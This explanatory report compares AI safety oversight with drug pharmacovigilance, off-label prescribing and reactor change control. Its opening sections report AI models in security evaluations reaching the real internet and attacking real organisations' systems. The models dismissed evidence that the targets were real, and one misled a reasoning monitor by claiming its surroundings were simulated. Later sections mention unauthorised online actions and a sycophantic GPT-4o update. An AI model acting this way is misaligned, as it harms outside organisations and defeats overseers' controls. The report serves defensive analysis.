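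OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strongly, aiming to prevent the failure of any single service from opening a route to the internet. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, OpenAI now requires their reasoning to be monitored. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

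### The open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a simpler failure. Anthropic assumed that the test environments had no internet access and told its models so, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the environments, had left the connection open. Three models gained access to real organisations' systems.

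Neither company had noticed. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected them either. Rep. Casar's office criticised Anthropic because the earliest case then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

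Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, but later revised this view. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and had taken harmful actions to complete their tasks. One recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Another stopped when it realised this, but usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.

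Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's case is that a capable model can defeat a sound boundary. They also show that a developer can believe for months that a limit is in place when it isn't, and that it can't rely on the model to stop where the limit should have been. In a simulated version of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

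Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has added a guard that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are out of bounds and check that each task can be solved.

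Anthropic also tested how well monitors would have detected the first three incidents. Its new blocking guards caught them reliably, but monitors that examined the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed one because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. This failure violates Sha's condition that the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one. The successful results are less reassuring because Anthropic already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

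### How much the designers still need to know

Limiting what a model may do reduces how much its developer has to know about what it can do. For example, a developer that knows a model can't get an internet connection doesn't need to know everything the model could do with one. But the developer still has to know whether the model can get around the limit, and that depends on the model's abilities.

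Anthropic asks outside testers to test the sandbox by having the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. A successful escape exposes a flaw that engineers can repair. If the model fails to escape, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, as with any test for a hidden ability. A later model, or many copies of the same model that find a way to work together, may still escape from the same sandbox.

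Isolation also doesn't help when the job requires an outside connection. In another test in 2026, AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position if it had to negotiate with suppliers by email. The company could have an employee read and send each message, or restrict the agent to standard order forms. With forms, the company could check every order automatically but would have to do the negotiating itself.

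## How does drug safety find effects that trials missed?

Nobody can restrict which organs a medicine affects once a patient has swallowed it, so drug regulators rely less on limiting what a product can do and more on observing what it does. They require trials before approval, and they and the manufacturers keep looking for harm afterwards. Detecting and assessing a medicine's harmful effects, mostly after approval, is called pharmacovigilance.

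### What trials leave open

Most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news service. Several trials together may include a few thousand. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none develops liver failure. By the rule of three, which works for patients as it does for software tests, the 95% upper bound on the risk is

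3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

If a million people then take the drug, it could cause up to 1,000 cases of liver failure, which would still be consistent with the trial results. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the trials would have no cases, but a million users would have about 100.

The rule suits harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks are common even without it, so researchers have to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Suppose 500 patients take the drug for six months and 500 take a placebo. Each group contributes 250 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). If the placebo group has 0.8 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years and the drug doubles that rate, the expected counts are about two cases in the placebo group and four in the drug group, a difference that chance alone often produces.

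Trials are also selective. Few patients with heart disease could take part in the trials of rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis. Yet *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of people aged 65 and over with prescriptions for arthritis also had prescriptions for cardiovascular disease. Doctors may also prescribe a drug for conditions that its trials did not cover.

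### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

The oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells a regulator that they suspect a drug has caused harm. In the US these reports go into the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 and moved the data into it from its predecessor, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). AEMS also replaces separate databases for vaccines and animal drugs, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

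A report records a suspicion, so somebody has to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. One common method, the Naranjo scale, has ten questions. Assessors ask, for example, whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it, and whether there is objective evidence of it. They rate the drug a "definite" cause if the answers total nine or more points, a "probable" cause for five to eight, and a "possible" cause for one to four.

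This takes time, and the FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) had language models gather the evidence for 215 reports. A person still turned the models' findings into scores, and the resulting classifications agreed with those of human experts for 79% of the drug-reaction pairs.

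### A worked signal

No reader could spot every pattern in two million reports. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs. With invented figures:

| | Reports that name the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

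The proportional reporting ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

This ratio of 6 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that the drug makes the event six times as likely, because the table leaves out how many people took each drug. The ratio would be 6 whether the 30 cases came from 100,000 people taking this drug (3 in 10,000) or from ten million (3 in a million).

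The ratio can also change while the drug's effects stay the same. Suppose patients send in another 1,000 reports about the same drug, all about nausea. The event then makes up 30 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 3. If a news story instead prompts doctors to send in 30 more reports of the event, the ratio rises to about 12.

Ratios based on few reports are also unreliable. A drug with one report of the event among 33 reports also has a ratio of about 6, but its standard 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 42, compared with 4.2 to 8.6 for the first drug. Analysts often use methods that pull ratios based on few reports towards 1, and judge the signal by the lower end of the interval. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) required the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2.

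### From signal to action

People then look for explanations other than the drug. For instance, arthritis patients tend to be old, so heart attacks will probably make up a large share of the reports about any arthritis drug. If no other explanation accounts for the signal, researchers test it in a study with a proper comparison group. In a case-control study, they take patients who had the event, match each with similar patients who did not, and compare how many in each group were using the drug. A randomised trial gives stronger evidence but can take years. The FDA can require manufacturers to carry out studies after approval, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* lists four legal authorities for doing so.

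The regulator's response depends on how serious and certain the harm is and how badly patients need the drug. The regulator can add the effect to the label or require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. It can restrict distribution, for example by requiring a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy supplies a drug that causes birth defects. It can also withdraw approval, though the manufacturer may take the drug off the market first.

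### Searching health records

Spontaneous reporting depends on somebody suspecting the drug. In active surveillance, analysts instead search records that doctors, hospitals and insurers create for other purposes. The FDA set up its Sentinel System for this in 2008. Patadia and colleagues report that by 2016 Sentinel could draw on medical and pharmacy data for 178 million health plan members. The organisations that supply the data keep it themselves, run the FDA's analyses on it and return the results.

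Such records supply the number missing from the table above. Suppose 100,000 members start a new drug and 150 of them have the event within a year, while 50 of 100,000 similar members on an older drug do. Analysts can then calculate rates of 1.5 and 0.5 per 1,000, a ratio of 3. But doctors may have given the new drug to sicker patients, which would raise its rate even if it were harmless. The records also miss many complaints that people don't see a doctor about.

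### Rofecoxib

Merck developed the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen can cause. The older drugs block two forms of an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, COX-1 and COX-2. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, which is active where tissue is inflamed. But COX-2 is also the body's main source of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots. A drug that reduces prostacyclin without reducing the substances that promote clotting might therefore cause heart attacks and strokes.

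The FDA gave rofecoxib a six-month priority review because the drug might cause fewer stomach problems. It approved the drug on 20 May 1999 (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). The approval relied on data from about 5,000 patients, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*.

The first clear warning came from a Merck trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of rofecoxib. The rofecoxib group had fewer ulcers, but 0.5% of its patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and the trial had no placebo group to show which. Many people at first attributed the result to naproxen. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart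 attacks, but later observational studies suggested that it prevented about one in seven.

Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000. The FDA's advisers discussed it in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002, 22 months after the submission. By then, more evidence was available. Researchers later pooled the randomised trials that had reported by the end of 2000 and counted 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, with 2.3 times the risk on rofecoxib. In August 2004, an FDA-sponsored study found that patients on the highest recommended dose of rofecoxib had three times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death as patients on celecoxib, a rival drug. Merck replied that it "strongly disagrees", according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*.

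### The APPROVe trial

Sales of rofecoxib ended because of APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether three years of the drug would prevent new bowel polyps (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). The researchers enrolled 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed and randomly assigned them to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo. The patients and their doctors did not know who was taking which, and neither did the outside experts who reviewed each suspected clot, heart attack or stroke.

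| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Events in the first 18 months | 22 | 20 |
| Events in the second 18 months | 24 | 6 |

Rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk (ratio 1.92, 95% interval 1.19 to 3.11), causing one extra event for about every 140 patient-years. Ten patients died in each group. The researchers stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day. About two million people were taking it at the time, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*.

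Patients in APPROVe did not need a painkiller every day, so half of them could take a placebo for years. That made it possible to answer the question VIGOR had left open. Merck had planned to use the trial to assess rofecoxib's effects on the heart, so the discovery wasn't pure luck. But enrolment only began in February 2000, nine months after the drug's approval, and each patient's treatment was due to last three years. Merck withdrew the drug four years and three months after submitting VIGOR's results.

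Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. The journal corrected the article in 2006. HealthDay reported that the researchers had used a different statistical test from the one they described. They also deleted the statement that event rates were similar in the first 18 months. NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who said that nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe.

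Even the original figures did not rule out a doubling of the risk from the start. The two groups had only 22 and 20 events in the first 18 months, and the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.15. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told CBS News that Merck's defence in lawsuits had relied on there being no risk before 18 months.

Rofecoxib harmed people, but how many is far less certain. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) apply an estimate of 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients to the 80 million people who used the drug. This gives about 1.3 million extra events, but only if all 80 million took rofecoxib for about as long as the trial's patients. If instead two million people were taking it at any given time over the whole 5.4 years, their use would total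 about 11 million patient-years. At the trial's excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, that makes roughly 77,000 extra events. Both figures are rough, and they differ by a factor of about 17 because neither is based on an accurate count of how long people took the drug.

### Could health records have shown it sooner?

Patadia and colleagues looked back at when health records and spontaneous reports could each have first linked rofecoxib to heart attacks. In European health records covering 30 million people, rofecoxib was associated with 4.5 times the rate of heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of spontaneous reports, the link did not reach the threshold for a signal until the fourth quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib. Most arrived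 years late, with surges in 2006 and 2008, probably because of publicity and lawsuits.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to spontaneous reports. Patadia and colleagues list three search terms for VigiBase, but plain "myocardial infarction", the usual medical name for a heart attack, is not among them, so they may have missed earlier reports under that name. Their method for health records also did not correct for differences between patients who took rofecoxib and those who did not. They estimate that delays in accessing records could have held up the discovery by six months to a year.

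Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried a pair of more careful methods on British general practice records. Their case-control study compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 matched users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the association became statistically significant with three years of data. Their case-crossover study compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This comparison cancels out fixed differences between people, such as sex. It showed an 83% higher risk, which became significant after two years.

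The same records gave 18% or 83%, depending on the study design. Part of the higher figure may reflect rofecoxib's growing popularity, since patients were more likely to be taking it in later months whether or not it harmed them. Both teams also knew what they were looking for. An analyst in 2000 who screened 1,000 drugs for 100 possible harms would have tested 100,000 pairs. At a 5% error rate, about 5,000 pairs would have looked significant by chance, and the analyst would have had to distinguish the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks from those false positives.

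### How often regulators find new harms

Safety problems often emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed, for a median of 11.7 years, the 183 new drugs and 39 new biologics (medicines made from living sources) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these 222 products, 71, or 32%, had at least one later safety event. For these products, the first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events consisted of 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals.

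Events were about twice as frequent for products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit. They were less than half as frequent for products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, so a quick review like rofecoxib's is not in itself a sign of danger. These counts cover only official actions, so they omit undiscovered harms and may include warnings about risks that later turn out to be small.

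Other studies can report higher rates because they also count milder actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, and Downing and colleagues did not count such entries. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%.

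Some discoveries take much longer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of the drug's introduction.

### Missing reports

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. Most serious reactions also went unreported, 95% in hospital studies and 80% in general practice.

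If 94% of cases are missing, each report represents about 17 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, the missing share ranged from 82% to 98%, or about 6 to 50 cases per report. A regulator therefore can't calculate a rate by multiplying reports by a standard figure.

Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio less, provided it affects all drugs and events equally. If doctors reported half as many cases of everything, every number in the worked table would halve and the ratio would still be 6. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors are less likely to suspect a drug of causing one kind of event. For example, few doctors would first suspect an arthritis pill when an elderly patient has a heart attack, because heart attacks at that age have many ordinary causes.

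Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and it causes 50 cases of a liver disease that normally affects one person in a million. Even if doctors report only 6% of cases, the regulator receives three reports of a disease it would rarely see, which may be enough to start an investigation. If the drug instead raises heart attacks among those people from 5,000 to 6,000, it causes 20 times as many cases, but doctors may not report any of them.

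## What happens when an approved product is used for something nobody tested?

Regulators approve a medicine for particular diseases, patients and doses, because those are what its manufacturer has tested. Doctors may also prescribe it for other purposes, which is called off-label use. The label is the approved information that comes with the medicine, including what it treats, how to take it and its known risks.

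The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives examples of off-label use, including using a drug for a different type of cancer than the one it was approved to treat, taking two tablets a day instead of one, and drinking a solution of a drug approved as a capsule. A doctor may also give a child a drug tested only in adults, or keep a patient for years on a drug whose trial lasted eight weeks. Approval means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the approved use. A side effect that cancer patients would accept may be far too serious for someone who only wants to lose weight.

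In the US, the FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors. A licensed doctor can therefore prescribe an approved drug for almost any purpose, as Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for the US Congress. Manufacturers, however, may promote a drug only for its approved uses. Texas accused AstraZeneca of promoting the antipsychotic Seroquel for children although its label was for adults, and the company settled the case in 2018.

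If companies could advertise untested uses, they would have less reason to pay for trials. Even now they rarely run trials of an off-label use once it is well established. But they can share some scientific information about these uses with doctors. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* reports that the FDA would not treat this, on its own, as evidence that a company intends a new use if the company follows the agency's recommendations. However, the FDA issued that guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), with a notice that it was not yet in force, pending a decision by the White House budget office.

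### How much off-label use has evidence behind it?

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, matched 160 common drugs with the diagnoses for which US doctors had prescribed them in 2001. They estimated that 21% of use was off-label, or about 150 million drug mentions in the national data. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support. Multiplying the two percentages gives

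0.21 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15,

so about 15% of all use was both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label share varied widely between drugs, and reached 83% for the epilepsy drug gabapentin. A lack of support doesn't mean that a treatment failed, only that the evidence for it was weak or missing.

These figures are 25 years old, and other estimates of off-label prescribing range from 12% to 38%. The estimates are uncertain partly because US doctors don't have to write a drug's purpose on the prescription, so pharmacy records often don't show which uses are off-label. New drugs can also spread quickly beyond their approved uses. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a study in which off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of approval.

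Researchers in Quebec had better data. Doctors there recorded why they prescribed each new drug, why they stopped or changed a drug, and the nature of any adverse event, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) used these records to follow 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions. HMP Global Learning Network reports that about 12% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 81% of those lacked strong evidence.

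Off-label use led to 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment, compared with 12.5 for approved use. The difference amounts to about one extra event for every 116 years of treatment. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, the researchers found these risks:

| Type of use | Risk relative to approved use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All off-label use | 1.44 | 1.30 to 1.60 |
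| Off-label without strong evidence | 1.54 | 1.37 to 1.72 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.38 |

The extra risk was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. The researchers concluded that well-supported off-label use was as safe as approved use, but their confidence interval extends to a 38% higher risk. Differences between patients may also explain some of the extra risk. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes a researcher who expects off-label patients to be more vulnerable already, which may be why manufacturers left them out of trials.

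Ordinary reporting systems rarely allow this comparison. In Germany, only 3.5% of reports of drug reactions in children and adolescents (722 of 20,854) explicitly mentioned off-label use, according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*. The real share was probably higher, since doctors often have to treat children with drugs nobody has tested on them.

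### Fenfluramine and phentermine

Fenfluramine and phentermine suppress appetite. The FDA approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each to be taken alone for a short time, such as a few weeks. By the 1990s doctors were widely prescribing them together as "fen-phen", often for many months. NEJM Clinician (1997) reports more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996.

Staff who did heart scans at a practice in Fargo, North Dakota, were the first to suspect that the drugs were damaging heart valves. On 8 July 1997, doctors made public 24 cases, all in women who had taken the combination. The FDA issued a warning the same day and wrote to 700,000 doctors and health institutions asking them to report similar cases. By the end of September it had 113 reports that met its definition of valve disease, according to CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to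 Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997). Twenty-seven of these patients needed new valves, and three died after the surgery.

Many people with a leaking valve have no symptoms, so reports from doctors could not show how common the damage was. Five groups had scanned the hearts of 284 patients who had taken the drugs but had no obvious heart problems. About 33% had valve disease, compared with an expected 5% or less. On 15 September, ten weeks after the first public report, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and a closely related drug, dexfenfluramine.

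CDC estimated that 1.2 million to 4.7 million Americans had taken one of these two drugs. It divided about 14 million prescriptions, each for roughly a month, by a typical treatment of 12 or 3 months. If 33% of the lower number had valve disease, there would have been about 390,000 cases. That figure could be far too high, because the surveys were preliminary, had no comparison group and did not choose most of their patients at random. But even if it were ten times too high, the 113 reports would have included fewer than one case in 300.

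Combining the drugs probably wasn't the main cause. Of the 113 patients, 89 had taken fenfluramine with phentermine, but 16 had taken only dexfenfluramine and two only fenfluramine. None had taken phentermine alone. The FDA had approved dexfenfluramine for longer use in 1996, but noted that nobody had established its safety beyond a year. Off-label prescribing increased the harm by exposing more people for longer. Half of the patients in the reports had taken the drugs for nine months or more. Fenfluramine had been on the US market for 24 years by the time of the reports, mostly without such heavy use.

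### Off-label uses that became standard treatment

A ban on off-label prescribing would also prevent many useful treatments. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* gives aspirin and many prescriptions for children as examples of responsible off-label use. Ophthalmologists often treat macular degeneration, an eye disease, with the cancer drug Avastin because it costs much less than Lucentis, which the same manufacturer developed for the eye. Doctors gave the anaesthetic ketamine to people with depression before the FDA approved esketamine, a related nasal spray, for depression that other treatments had not relieved.

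Off-label use is especially common in cancer treatment. Bodie describes a study of 43 cancer drugs and a compendium, a reference work that lists the uses specialists accept, whether or not the FDA has approved them. The compendium listed 451 accepted uses for these drugs, and 56% were off-label. The researchers considered 91% of the off-label uses well accepted. That figure isn't comparable to the 27% with strong support that Radley and colleagues found, because the compendium's editors had already left out uses they didn't accept, whereas the national survey included whatever doctors had prescribed.

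In 2020 the FDA approved fenfluramine for a different use, treating seizures in Dravet syndrome, a rare and life-threatening form of epilepsy. NeurologyLive reported at the time that patients had to have a heart scan before treatment, every six months during it and once after it ended. The drug was no safer for the heart than before, but doctors now knew to check for heart damage, and these patients had much more to gain from the treatment than people trying to lose weight.

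### How AI models differ from medicines

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug label. Its developer may publish test results and forbid certain uses, but usually doesn't list the tasks for which it has shown the model to be safe. Without such a list, nobody can sort a model's uses into approved and off-label, as the Quebec researchers did with prescriptions. A narrower product could have a label. For example, a company that sells an AI tool for writing up doctors' appointments could state which languages and medical specialties it has tested.

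A doctor decides whether an untested use is reasonable for a particular patient, and can lose the right to practise for deciding badly. Most people who use a chatbot decide for themselves what to use it for, with nobody in the doctor's role, and the developer may never learn what the use was. Doctors are also trained to recognise side effects and know where to report them. The staff in Fargo noticed the valve damage because they scanned many hearts and could ask what the patients had taken. But someone who loses money in a scam usually can't tell whether the criminal used a model, let alone which one.

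The fenfluramine molecule was the same in 2020 as in 1973, so evidence from dieters in the 1990s could guide the treatment of children with epilepsy decades later. But developers replace an AI model's weights and users build new scaffolds, so evidence about last year's combination may not apply to this year's. Fen-phen is a closer parallel to a scaffold, because doctors combined two existing drugs in a way their approvals did not cover. Still, both drugs stayed the same while researchers investigated, which gave them time to count cases and compare patients.

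Patients harmed by a drug generally want their doctors to know, though the doctors often fail to report it. People who misuse a model have good reason to hide what they have done, and they may be the only ones who know that the model can do it. A drug regulator can at least start with people who took the drug, but AI misuse may harm someone who never used the model, so an investigator may have to start with the victim and work back to an unknown user.

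Models also differ from drugs in how quickly a developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it encouraged them to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). Once a company decides to withdraw a hosted model, it can do so within hours and for every user at once, whereas patients may still have a recalled drug at home. If a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and they do not get used up as a recalled drug does.

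### Adverse event reports for AI

Developers and regulators could still copy parts of the medical system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm from AI after release, much as they do for vaccines and aircraft.

Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers be required to report certain events and that users be able to do so voluntarily. The government would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It would then review the reports and extend the list. Bommasani and colleagues also want the system to reveal unforeseen risks, which a short list could easily exclude. They would partly solve this by defining events by what happened, such as injuries, damaged property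 or lost money. People could then report a financial loss from a new kind of AI fraud even if no official had thought of that fraud.

Developers might not report everything, even if the law required it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They suggest legal protection for those who report, and point to a US system in which NASA collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator. The government would also need staff to read and investigate the reports. For comparison, handling mandatory cyber incident reports is estimated to cost one US agency billions of dollars over ten years.

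One of their suggestions is to let a developer earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. This would weaken the system, because the main reason to collect reports is to find what such tests missed. The developer of a well-tested model might have fewer harms to report, but they would be the ones nobody had expected.

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would combine the reports and act once a pattern emerged. For example, a hospital might learn from clinicians' reports that its AI note-taking tool often makes mistakes about drugs that patients take on a schedule, even though each mistake might have looked like a slip on its own. The hospital could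 then warn its staff, and the developer could correct the tool.

Such a system could detect problems that don't attract attention online. OpenAI learned of the problem with its GPT-4o update partly because the model flattered all kinds of users, and they posted funny or alarming examples. A fault that affects only a few patients with one disease is much less likely to be noticed that way. But the proposal is mostly untested, and Dai and colleagues know of no such public system for AI in mainstream use. They add that the EU's AI Act and a UN resolution call for public feedback after release, but only in general terms.

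Existing incident databases are broader and less detailed. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about any AI system, while the OECD uses software to search the news for incidents. Many entries describe how people used a system rather than how the system behaved. One entry records that police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned.

| System | Who reports | What it counts | Is the number of uses known? |
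|---|---|---|---|
| US drug reports | Doctors, patients and manufacturers | Suspected harm from a drug | Not from the reports; analysts need prescription or insurance records |
| Proposal by Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must, users may | Defined harms, starting with a short list | Partly, if companies publish downloads and queries |
| AI incident databases | Members of the public, or software that searches the news | Mostly news events involving any AI system | No |
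| Proposal by Dai and colleagues | Anyone affected by the system | Bad experiences with one system | Only if the developer or customer shares usage data |

### Counting uses

Without the number of uses, reports can give a misleading comparison. Suppose one model has 40 reports of dangerous medical advice and another has 20. If the first answered a billion queries and the second 100 million, the rates are

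40 / 1,000 million = 0.04 per million and 20 / 100 million = 0.2 per million.

The second model has half as many reports as the first but five times as many per query. Comparing the models this way assumes that medical questions make up the same share of each model's queries. If 10% of the second model's queries are medical and 1% of the first's are, the second model has 2 reports per million medical queries and the first has 4, which reverses the ranking. A developer that counts only total queries has the same problem as a US pharmacy that knows how many pills it sold but not what patients took them for.

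Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users. This would cover open models too, whose developers often can't track use themselves. Download figures would still be a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model and never run it while another uses it to serve a million customers. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 15% for information about their models' effects after release, the lowest average of any area.

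A developer can learn more about what people use a model for by analysing conversations. Anthropic's system Clio groups conversations with Claude by topic and uses Claude to label the groups. It can find unexpected uses that nobody has reported. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and a topic label may not show whether an answer caused harm.

### New abilities without any harm

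Most incident systems collect reports only after something goes wrong. A newly discovered ability may cause no harm for months, or cause harm that nobody connects with the model. When users found that step-by-step prompting made models better at solving problems, they had no adverse event to report. A researcher who got a model to plan an attack on a power grid and then stopped would have none to report either.

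The European Commission's Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers to gather information about abilities as well as harms. Medicine also has a way to record new uses before they hurt anyone. The cancer compendium lists off-label uses with the strength of the evidence for each, and Medicare, the US public insurer, relies on it when deciding what to pay for. A similar record for a model could list each newly found ability, the prompts and scaffold needed to produce it, and how often it appeared in repeated trials. Testers could then try the same setup on other models.

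Doctors who discover a useful treatment have good reasons to publish it, but a company that finds a profitable use for a model might prefer to keep it secret, and a criminal certainly would. The most dangerous entries would also have to stay confidential, because instructions that help a tester reproduce an ability would help an attacker too.

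## When does a changed model need a new assessment?

Test results describe a model as it was at the time of testing. Within a few months, the developer may have trained it further, other companies may have built new software around it, and users may have found better prompts. A full assessment after every such change is impractical, so developers and regulators need rules for deciding which changes require one. Engineers call this change control. US reactor operators check each change as it arises, while makers of medical devices can have a range of changes approved in advance.

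### Checking each change to a reactor

The reactor rule is 10 CFR 50.59, printed in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and shows that it will do its job. It may change the plant without asking the NRC if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. It must get a licence amendment first if the change would:

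- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
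- exceed or alter a design basis limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of analysis in the report

Suppose an operator fits both motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps with digital controllers that run the same software. Each controller may be more reliable than the one it replaces, so the change would not need approval under the second criterion. But a single software fault could now stop both pumps. If the report assumed that only one would fail at a time, losing both is a malfunction with a new result, and the operator needs approval.

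If the operator decides it doesn't need approval, it must write down why. It keeps its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

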